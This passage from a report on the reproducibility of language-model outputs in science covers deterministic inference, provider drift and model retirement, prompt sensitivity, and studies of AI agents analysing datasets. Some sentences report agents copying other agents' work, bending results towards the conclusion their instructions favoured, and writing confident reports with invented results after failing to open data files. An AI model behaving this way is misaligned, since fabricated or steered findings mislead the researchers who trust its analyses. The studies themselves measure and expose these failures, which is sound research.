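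Other systems keep the fast kernels but control the conditions in which they run. CoRun processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. BlockLock also fixes the batch size, but processes several prompts together by giving each one a row of fixed width. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs can still change when the server switches between kernels or changes their settings as the batch grows. Detent therefore fixes those choices before the server starts.

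These are the slowdowns that different teams measured:

| Method | Time compared with ordinary operation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, 2025 test | 1.6 to 2.1 times | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Batch-invariant kernels, one step with 32 requests | 4.6 times | Zhao and colleagues |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times | Xin and colleagues |
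| CoRun, one step with 32 requests | 1.7 times | Zhao and colleagues |
| BlockLock | 1.005 to 1.008 times | Qi and colleagues |
| Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times | Xin and colleagues |

SGLang and vLLM are widely used open-source programs for running models on a server. The largest slowdowns in their deterministic modes occurred when requests arrived faster than those modes could process them. In two cases where Xin and colleagues kept the load within the server's capacity, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

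The results in the last three rows come from the teams that built those systems, and they depend on the test. When Qi and colleagues built a version of CoRun for comparison, it took 3.12 to 3.28 times as long as ordinary batching. They also compared BlockLock with basic batching in PyTorch, a general programming library, rather than with an optimised server. Even so, the 2026 results suggest that determinism need not double the time it takes to run a model, as it did in the first version of the 2025 test.

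The other remedy is to calculate so precisely that the order of addition rarely matters. FP32 does this, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. LayerCast greatly reduces differences between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels do not address, but it does not guarantee identical texts.

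A laboratory that runs its own server can choose a deterministic mode. In vLLM, one setting turns on batch invariance, but according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature was still in beta in late 2026. It works on many recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have tested it with dozens of models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. It also covers sampling with a fixed seed. SGLang has a similar mode, but Xin and colleagues found that a seeded answer could change if another request in the same batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

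None of these systems guarantees identical output on every setup. Zhao and colleagues say CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes in hardware type, kernel version, number format or how the model is divided across GPUs. Detent's guarantee covers only one installation with one set of fixed choices. A laboratory that wants to reproduce a text exactly would therefore have to preserve the whole setup, not just the model and the prompt.

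### What hosted providers promise

Providers of hosted models offer much weaker assurances. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and does not guarantee determinism. Each response includes a fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be "mostly" identical. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then.

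OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company has marked it as outdated in its older interface and does not offer it in the newer one.

Many recent models no longer let users set the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, users should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, says the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 also removed these settings. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users report that OpenAI's small GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. APIYI, a reseller, found that GPT-6 Astra rejects the setting altogether.

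Users of these models cannot ask for greedy decoding, so they get variation from sampling as well as from the server. For now, a laboratory that needs identical text on every run has to run a model with downloadable weights on a server that it or a contractor controls.

### What determinism does not change

Determinism makes an output repeatable, but the model may have been just as likely to produce a different one. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each gave the same answers when the load changed from busy to overloaded. But they sometimes disagreed with each other because they add numbers in different orders, which can change the answer when the model's options are nearly tied. A user who sees only one of these systems can't tell when this has happened. The two systems' accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point, too little to show that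 either was better.

The guarantee also applies only to identical input. Any change to the request alters the scores and can flip a near tie, just as rounding can. Routine requests often contain a date, file name or new measurement. If an instrument reads 12.40 on Monday and 12.41 on Tuesday, a deterministic server may recommend a different next step on Tuesday. Repeating either request would only return the recommendation it produced the first time.

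## What happens when the model is updated or the request is reworded?

Providers update hosted models, sometimes without renaming them, and two scientists rarely word a request the same way. Either difference can change the answer, and repeating the same request a few times in one afternoon won't reveal either problem.

### What can change behind a product name

Drift is a change over time in how a model behaves under an unchanged product name. A provider can cause drift by training the weights further, or by replacing them with a version that stores each number with fewer digits and costs less to run. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other parts that a provider can change while the weights stay the same, including the system prompt (the provider's instructions added to the user's text), the filters that block some requests, the search tools, and the routing that decides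 which model handles a request. For example, if a provider added an instruction to keep answers short, the model's laboratory protocols might start to leave out waiting times.

Some changes are accidents or sabotage. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Providers also install new server software and processors, which can change how a model's scores are rounded.

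### General names and snapshots

A general name such as "gpt-5" refers to a product line, and the provider can point it at a newer version at any time. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version with its own identifier, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. If a methods section gives only that name, readers can't tell which version produced the results.

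A model's name does not always show whether it is a general name or a fixed version. In Google Cloud's *model versions*, "gemini-2.0-flash" is a general name for the fixed version "gemini-2.0-flash-001", but "gemini-2.5-pro" is both the general name and the fixed version.

Users also have to trust that a snapshot stays fixed. OpenAI has promised not to change a snapshot in ways that affect its outputs. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all offer versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each general model name currently refers to. None lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one described in the provider's safety reports.

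### What happens when a snapshot is retired

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. In late 2026, OpenAI's policy allowed shorter notice than usual for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covered only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Google gave two weeks' notice before switching a name ending in "latest" to a new model.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
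|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | The standard interface rejects them |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Google sends some of them to a newer model |

These periods are short compared with the time it takes to publish and repeat a scientific study. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. It gave only three months' notice for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which it will shut down in January 2027. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. It was the most consistent model in Mehta's 2026 experiment, and nobody can now repeat that part of the experiment through Anthropic's own interface. Amazon's Bedrock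 and some other platforms set their own retirement dates.

After a model is retired, researchers can still send a published study's prompts to its successor. But if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

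An automatic switch to another model is harder to notice than an error. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that Google has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December.

An update can also change how a model handles settings. Since October, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the newer model ignores any temperature the user sets. A script written for the older model at temperature zero could therefore keep running without an error while using a different model and random sampling. Anthropic's newest interface rejects requests that set a temperature, which at least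 alerts the user.

### An attempt to reproduce published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues examined 86 articles about language models from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 65 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code or data that seemed complete enough to try, but the team could run only five. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of about $500 per study, and checked whether the published values fell inside the 95% interval of the new ones. Two of the studies were only partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

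In one of the failures, the original study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. The best result in 15 new runs was 56%. The article did not specify the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues chose a snapshot from June 2023. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, so the model version may not explain the whole gap.

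In another study, a technique for summarising computer code had beaten a simpler prompt, but on a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5 it did worse than that prompt for two of the three programming languages tested.

Partial success can also be misleading. In one of the two partly reproducible studies, the precision of one configuration ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The published value of 75.2% fell inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible value.

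Missing or incomplete code and data were a bigger obstacle to reproducing studies than model updates. Of the 86 articles Angermeir and colleagues examined, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Retired models affected five of the 18 studies that seemed suitable for a reproduction attempt, and ten of the 18 did not specify the exact model version in their code. The team could not test whether OpenAI keeps its model snapshots stable because too few studies had used one.

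### Measuring drift

Drift is easy to confuse with ordinary variation between runs. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If a version disagrees with itself on 7% of questions, 8% disagreement between two versions is weak evidence of drift, but 40% is strong evidence.

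Aronson and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to genetics in *GPT-4 Performance, Nondeterminism, and Drift in Genetic Literature Review*. They had GPT-4 classify the evidence about genetic variants in scientific articles, using 72 article-variant pairs. By repeating the task between December 2023 and February 2024, they could separate variation within a day from drift across days. This resembles the ISO 5725 formula, with days in place of laboratories.

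Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so they repeat the request, average the values for each token, and compare the averages from two periods. To check whether the difference could be chance, they mix the samples from both periods, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

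On small models that the researchers had altered, the test could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The test works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did so.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At the six providers with the most frequent changes, each model changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average. If a model changes at random times, once a year on average, there is about a 39% chance that it will change during a six-month project. But their test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and many of the changes may have been too small to affect a scientific result.

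*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same general model name both times. They found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A change in a snapshot would be more worrying, because users choose snapshots to avoid drift. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case. The experiment used a GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback, and measured a link between the evaluator and the agents' preferences. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the snapshot's name were the same, and concluded that OpenAI must have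 changed the model. This is plausible, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce identical zeros, and this is only one case.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that users treat a new model version like any other software update and adopt it only after it passes their own tests. This works if users control when they switch. If the provider changes the model without notice, tests can only find problems afterwards, so a laboratory would have to repeat them regularly.

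### Why wording and layout matter

A model can also give a different answer when a request is reworded in a way that shouldn't matter. Two paraphrases may mean the same thing to a chemist, but the model receives different tokens. The wording can affect what kind of answer is likely, so a question phrased like an exam question may get a textbook answer, while a casual version may get one that resembles a forum post.

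Reordering a table also changes the calculation. Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If the control sample is in the first row, the model can use it when processing every other row. If the control is in the last row, the model has to process the other rows without it, although the whole table is available when the model writes the answer.

Chemistry has a further difficulty because the same molecule can be written in many ways. SMILES, a widely used notation, describes a molecule as a line of text in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches and digits mark where a ring closes. Aspirin can be written as CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O or, starting from another atom, as O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O. Its systematic name is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. Medical articles usually call it aspirin, while reaction databases often use SMILES, so a model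 may associate different facts with each form.

In *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) gave general-purpose models the same chemistry tasks with the molecules written as SMILES strings and as systematic names. The models gave consistent answers across the two notations at most 1% of the time. Additional training that rewarded agreement made the answers more consistent but not more accurate. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

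A laboratory can avoid much of this variation by using ordinary chemistry software to convert every molecule to one standard SMILES string before giving it to the model. The model might still make the same mistake each time. Asking in both notations can reveal some of these errors, because if a question has only one correct answer, two different answers can't both be right. But with agreement as low as 1%, this check would flag almost every question.

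Differences in wording also make published results hard to compare. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) warn against ranking chemistry systems by figures obtained with different prompts, model versions or settings. Even within one laboratory, comparing two wordings requires several runs of each, for the same reason that testing for drift does.

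### Open-weight models as a remedy

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A laboratory can store a copy, confirm years later that the file has not changed, and run the model again without the original developer's permission or servers. No provider can then add hidden instructions, redirect requests, silently update the model, or retire it while a published method still depends on it.

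The laboratory has to run the model itself to get these benefits, because companies that host open-weight models can change the software, hardware or weight precision. Fireworks, one such host, had the highest rate of change in the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts often do not fully disclose such changes.

Running a large model is expensive. Qwen3-235B's 235 billion weights take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single ordinary GPU can hold. An archived model also may not produce identical text on different hardware.

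Open-weight models may also be less capable than the best commercial ones. This matters less for classifying instrument readings, if the model is accurate enough, than for planning a difficult synthesis, where a weaker model might consistently produce the same bad plan. A frozen model also has no information about later discoveries unless the laboratory supplies it.

A laboratory that needs a commercial model can also run an open-weight one on the same tasks and publish both results. Angermeir and colleagues suggest such comparisons for dealing with model retirement, although they did not test whether this improves reproducibility. Once the commercial model is gone, others could still rerun the open-weight part of the study. Getting the same result as before would show that the data and code still worked, but they could not check the commercial model's answers.

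## How much do results differ when models analyse scientific data?

A laboratory can archive a model, fix its prompt and still get different results from the same data, because most research questions don't fully specify the analysis. They leave open which samples to exclude, how to measure the outcome and which statistical method to use. A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible. Ten forks with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible analyses.

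### Human analysts disagree too

In a many-analyst study, independent teams get the same data and the same question. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander cite one in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) and nine did not.

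In April 2026, *Nature* published a much broader test, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. Within a narrow tolerance, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts with many years of experience often disagreed too, according to *Same Data, Different Results* from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, so inexperience does not explain the differences.

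### One task, 480 attempts

Cui and Alexander gave language models a task that a junior analyst might do, using 3,718 records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code that combined twelve annual files, marked reappointments, calculated each department's yearly reappointment rate, related that rate to the number of appointments, and plotted the result.

Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received the task either as a single prompt or as five prompts, one per step. Each model made ten attempts with each prompt format at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which accepted only a temperature of 1, so all 80 of its attempts used that setting.

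The attempts differed in four respects:

| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The code runs and produces the expected files | Usually higher with one prompt than with five |
| Validity | The files have the right columns, data types and ranges | High for almost all combinations |
| Agreement | The output exactly matches a human analyst's, after rounding | Lowest for marking reappointments and calculating rates |
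| Consistency | The share of attempts that match the most common output | Some attempts differed even at temperature zero |

Splitting the task into five prompts made failures more common because an error in one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with a single prompt and none with five, because its code for the second step always looked for a file in the wrong place.

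Lowering the temperature had no consistent effect on completion, and attempts at temperature zero sometimes led to different conclusions. Most attempts, like the human analysis, found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate, but a few single-prompt attempts would have reported one.

The estimates formed distinct clusters, which suggests that a few early decisions in the analysis caused much of the variation. About 1.5% of the records (about 56 appointments) had no organisation listed, and the prompts gave no instructions for handling them. Some programs kept these records and others dropped them. Models also ordered tied records differently, which affected the appointment counted as a person's first. The resulting files could all look valid despite these differences.

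This was only one task on one dataset, and the models could not run their code and correct it. Agents can do both, which should prevent mistakes such as the wrong file location. But an agent would have no reason to recheck a program that drops 56 records without an error message.

### Dollars or shares

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested 150 agents that could run and correct their own code. The agents used two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse about seven billion rows of data on SPY, a fund that follows the US stock market. Each agent tested six hypotheses about whether a property of the market, such as trading volume or volatility, had changed between 2015 and 2024. Gao and Xiao kept the agents apart because some had found and copied others' work in trial runs.

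The clearest disagreement was about trading volume. The question did not specify whether to count dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars typically found that volume had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose, which meant investors could trade fewer shares for more money.

This one choice explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, including those that pointed in opposite directions. Significance tests account for chance variation in the data, but not for differences in what analysts choose to measure.

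No other hypothesis depended so heavily on a single fork. For the realised spread, a measure of trading costs, the most important fork explained only 14% of the variance. Technical choices could still reverse a result. One way to measure market efficiency is autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next. Agents that kept its sign found a typical change of −0.6% a year, and those that ignored the sign found +1.6%.

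The choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. A laboratory that switches from one model to the other could therefore get a different result even if each model is perfectly consistent.

### What review and imitation changed

Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers criticise each report and asked the agents to revise their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of the estimates changed by less than 11% for each hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

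Next, the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised their work again. The spread fell by 80 to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. But the agents seemed to be copying the reports rather than finding better reasons for their choices. For market efficiency, 71% of those that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one definition, most of the switches should have been in the same direction.

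Together, the three stages cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Gao and Xiao used simple instructions, so a better-designed review might work better. The person asking the question would still have to decide whether "volume" meant dollars or shares.

### Agents compared with human teams

Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers analysed trades in European stock-index futures. That study involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeat the task on the same data and compared 158 runs with the human results. For each hypothesis, the table shows the median estimate of the yearly change, in per cent, and the width of the range containing the middle 80% of estimates, in percentage points. "Clients" are investors who trade through a broker.

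| What might have changed | Median, GPT-5.2 | Median, humans | Range, GPT-5.2 | Range, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Share of client trades made through market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
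| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

GPT-5.2's estimates varied less than the human teams' on five of the six hypotheses, but far more on the sixth, which concerned the share of market orders. The ranges were narrower mainly because the model kept making the same choices. It usually fitted a straight-line trend, whereas the human teams split more evenly between that and averaging the relative changes. Some human teams also removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of the trading day, which the model rarely did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

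Huang and colleagues call the differences from the human results "AI errors", but they take no position on which results are right. The comparison is also imperfect because the data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 received only a description of the data and wrote code to run on a local computer. It could not look through the trades for anything odd.

The agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment also used a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 fitted a trend, and none averaged relative changes, the method that 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this.

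*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents often tried many more analyses than human researchers, but their estimates mostly stayed close to the human range. This could happen if the agents tended to report a conventional analysis after trying many. The agents could also reproduce the general conclusions of a published study, but they matched its exact estimates only when they had the original code.

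### Instructions that favour a conclusion

The agents described so far had no reason to prefer a particular answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether varying the instructions would change the conclusions. Its agents analysed the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and surveys of American voters. The instructions ranged from a warning that the hypothesis was probably false to a demand for the strongest possible evidence for it. All the agents working on a dataset had to estimate the same quantity, which ruled out disagreements like the one about dollars and shares.

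An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs it checked (67%). Among the accepted runs, the share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most demanding instructions, depending on the dataset. If one accepted run is picked at random from each extreme, one will support the hypothesis and the other will not at least 34 to 66% of the time. The run that does not support it may be inconclusive or show the opposite effect.

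Explicit pressure had by far the largest effect. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the strongest pressure, compared with 23% under neutral instructions, but many of the runs it accepted still leaned towards the requested answer.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that telling agents different beliefs can be enough to make their results differ. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that it strengthens that support, then asked all of them to analyse the same survey data rigorously. They did the same for three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They used 20 agents for each belief, which produced 160 reports. Each agent tried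 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

On immigration and coffee, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. On the other two questions, believers reported larger effects than sceptics. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

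Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could create a difference through their choices alone. The two groups had almost identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the gap widened again when they chose which analysis to report. For example, when a simple analysis showed a slightly negative effect, one anti-immigration agent accepted it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and adjusted for them. This long search for an analysis may explain why a belief had more influence here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

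An AI reviewer from a different company found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field each judged the same sample of 40, and 31 of these (78%) got a pass from at least two of them. However, another AI agent had fixed statistical problems before the review, and the reviewers saw a summary of each method rather than the code, so they could have missed programming mistakes. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other (0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviews show that opposite conclusions can both look reasonable to someone reading a published paper, but they don't show that all 137 analyses were correct.

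### Errors and defensible choices

Some variation between analyses comes from errors, and nobody has a good reason to keep a result once someone points out the error behind it. The code may not do what the report claims, or the method may not suit how the data were collected. In early tests by Bertran and colleagues, some agents could not open the data files but wrote confident reports with invented results. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, one agent combined two tables incorrectly and filled a variable with zeros.

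A defensible choice is different because analysts can know all the facts and still disagree. For example, counting dollars and counting shares are both reasonable ways to measure volume. The missing organisation names in the New Brunswick data fall in between. Either treatment might be acceptable, but the person who wrote the prompt could have specified one in a single sentence.

A laboratory can separate variation caused by errors from other variation by removing the errors first and measuring what remains. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published studies. One agent lists the possible analysis choices, and a second judges whether each is valid before anyone has seen the results. A third runs the acceptable combinations, and a fourth checks the code. For ten published studies, the system listed 1,857 choices and rated 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid. The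 code checks found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy.

The remaining analyses showed how much each study's result depended on its authors' choices. In one study, all 216 analyses found an effect in the published direction. In another, only 22% of 108 analyses did, and none of them was statistically significant.

Deciding what counts as an error also takes judgement. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, the two systems agreed on only 221 of the 334 options that both had listed (66%), and on the overall verdict for six of the ten studies. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) analysed more than 300 papers, but each only once, so nobody knows how much its lists and ratings would change on another run.

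Laboratories should correct errors but keep defensible choices visible, and forcing runs to agree can hide those choices. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 agents based on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The middle half of their volume estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Anthropic agents. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that trading had clearly declined. The one agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 5.8% a year, and a majority vote would have discarded that result as an outlier.

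A laboratory can use one method every time, for example by giving the model a fixed tool for fitting spectra. This is reasonable if the laboratory reports the choice and checks whether the alternatives would change the conclusion. A detailed written method can also make results more consistent. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the method that one human team had used on the red-card data, most of the estimates were close to that team's result, even though the agents could depart from it.

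### How cheap reruns make selective reporting easier

If different runs reach different conclusions, a scientist can keep running the agent until it gives the conclusion they want. If one run in five supports a hypothesis, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so ten would cost about $17. Scientists can also try many analyses without an agent, but each one takes them much longer.

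The scientist can then publish the favourable run with its data and code. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same numbers, and a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the method. But the publication leaves out the nine other runs, most of which disagreed with the published one.

This can happen without intent to deceive. A scientist who gets a surprising result may suspect a mistake and run the agent again, but may not think to do so after an expected result. Over many projects, this habit favours expected results, even if each decision seems sensible.

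Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times with models from at least two providers, and considering the whole distribution of results. Bertran and colleagues argue that scientists should publish their exact prompts along with the data and code, because the wording can affect the conclusion. Agents have an advantage over people because software can record every analysis an agent tries, but the record only helps if it includes the runs that the scientist abandoned.

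### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure, the m-value, of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value treats the analysis as fixed and considers how the result might vary with new data. The m-value treats the data as fixed and considers how the result might vary with the analysis:

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*₀), P(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}

Here *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference collection. If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The doubling allows for results that are unusually high or low, as in a two-sided p-value.

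For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built a reference collection from 60 agents, a third of them in favour of immigration, a third against and a third neutral. The collection cost about $100 and contained 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review. Of these, 71% found a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than the limited sample of survey data.

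They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human researchers. If these had been random draws from the collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of those from humans and 16.7% of those from the agents fell below 0.05. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that none of the agents had used, and an unusual method can produce an unusual result without selective reporting.

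The m-value also depends on which agents contribute to the collection. If 10% of the analyses by pro-immigration agents give a result at least as high as the reported one, compared with 1% of those by each of two other groups of equal size, the average is 4% and the m-value is 0.08. Without the pro-immigration agents, the m-value falls to 0.02, although the data and the reported result are the same. But Miao and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered little. When they rebuilt the collection with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the m-values of 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05.

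A typical result, like a consistent one, can still be wrong. If most agents make the same mistake, the correct result may have a low m-value. So a low m-value is a good reason to ask why a scientist chose an analysis and what else they tried, but it can't show that the result is wrong or that anyone acted dishonestly.

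## How much do results differ when models choose experiments and run instruments?

When a model chooses experiments, an early choice can change the rest of the campaign, so properly measuring how much results vary means repeating the whole campaign. This is much easier in a simulation than in a laboratory.

### Twenty simulated campaigns per model

Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, had five reasoning models search for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen under light. The ten possible ingredients included a catalyst, three dyes, two bases and salt. A statistical model fitted to 1,027 real experiments predicted the result of each simulated experiment. The best possible mixture gave 28.37 micromoles of hydrogen per hour.

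Each campaign had 150 experiments in batches of ten. The language model chose the first five batches, then the software alternated between the language model and Bayesian optimisation. The team ran 20 campaigns with each model and 20 with Bayesian optimisation alone. Results from Bayesian optimisation alone also vary, because it starts from random mixtures. The table shows the best rate found by the end of a campaign, in micromoles per hour.

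| Method | Average of 20 campaigns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| With o4-mini | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| With GPT-5 mini | 21.5 | 2.8 |
| With GPT-5 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| With o3 | 25.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 and o3 had almost the same average, but GPT-5 found the best possible mixture in nine campaigns and o3 in only four. GPT-5 also had some much worse campaigns. A laboratory that can repeat the search and keep the best result might therefore prefer GPT-5, while one that can run only one campaign might prefer o3.

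One Gemini campaign ended at 9.25, less than half of Gemini's average, because the model failed to format its first mixtures correctly and the software used random ones instead. A GPT-5 campaign ended at 12.77, about half of GPT-5's average. The model tried dyes first because it had found papers reporting that they help similar catalysts. Later it wrongly concluded that bases were harmful, although the best mixture contains two of them. By the time it tried bases again, it had too few experiments left to catch up. A simple software check could catch the formatting failure, but many chemists would have found GPT-5's early choices reasonable.

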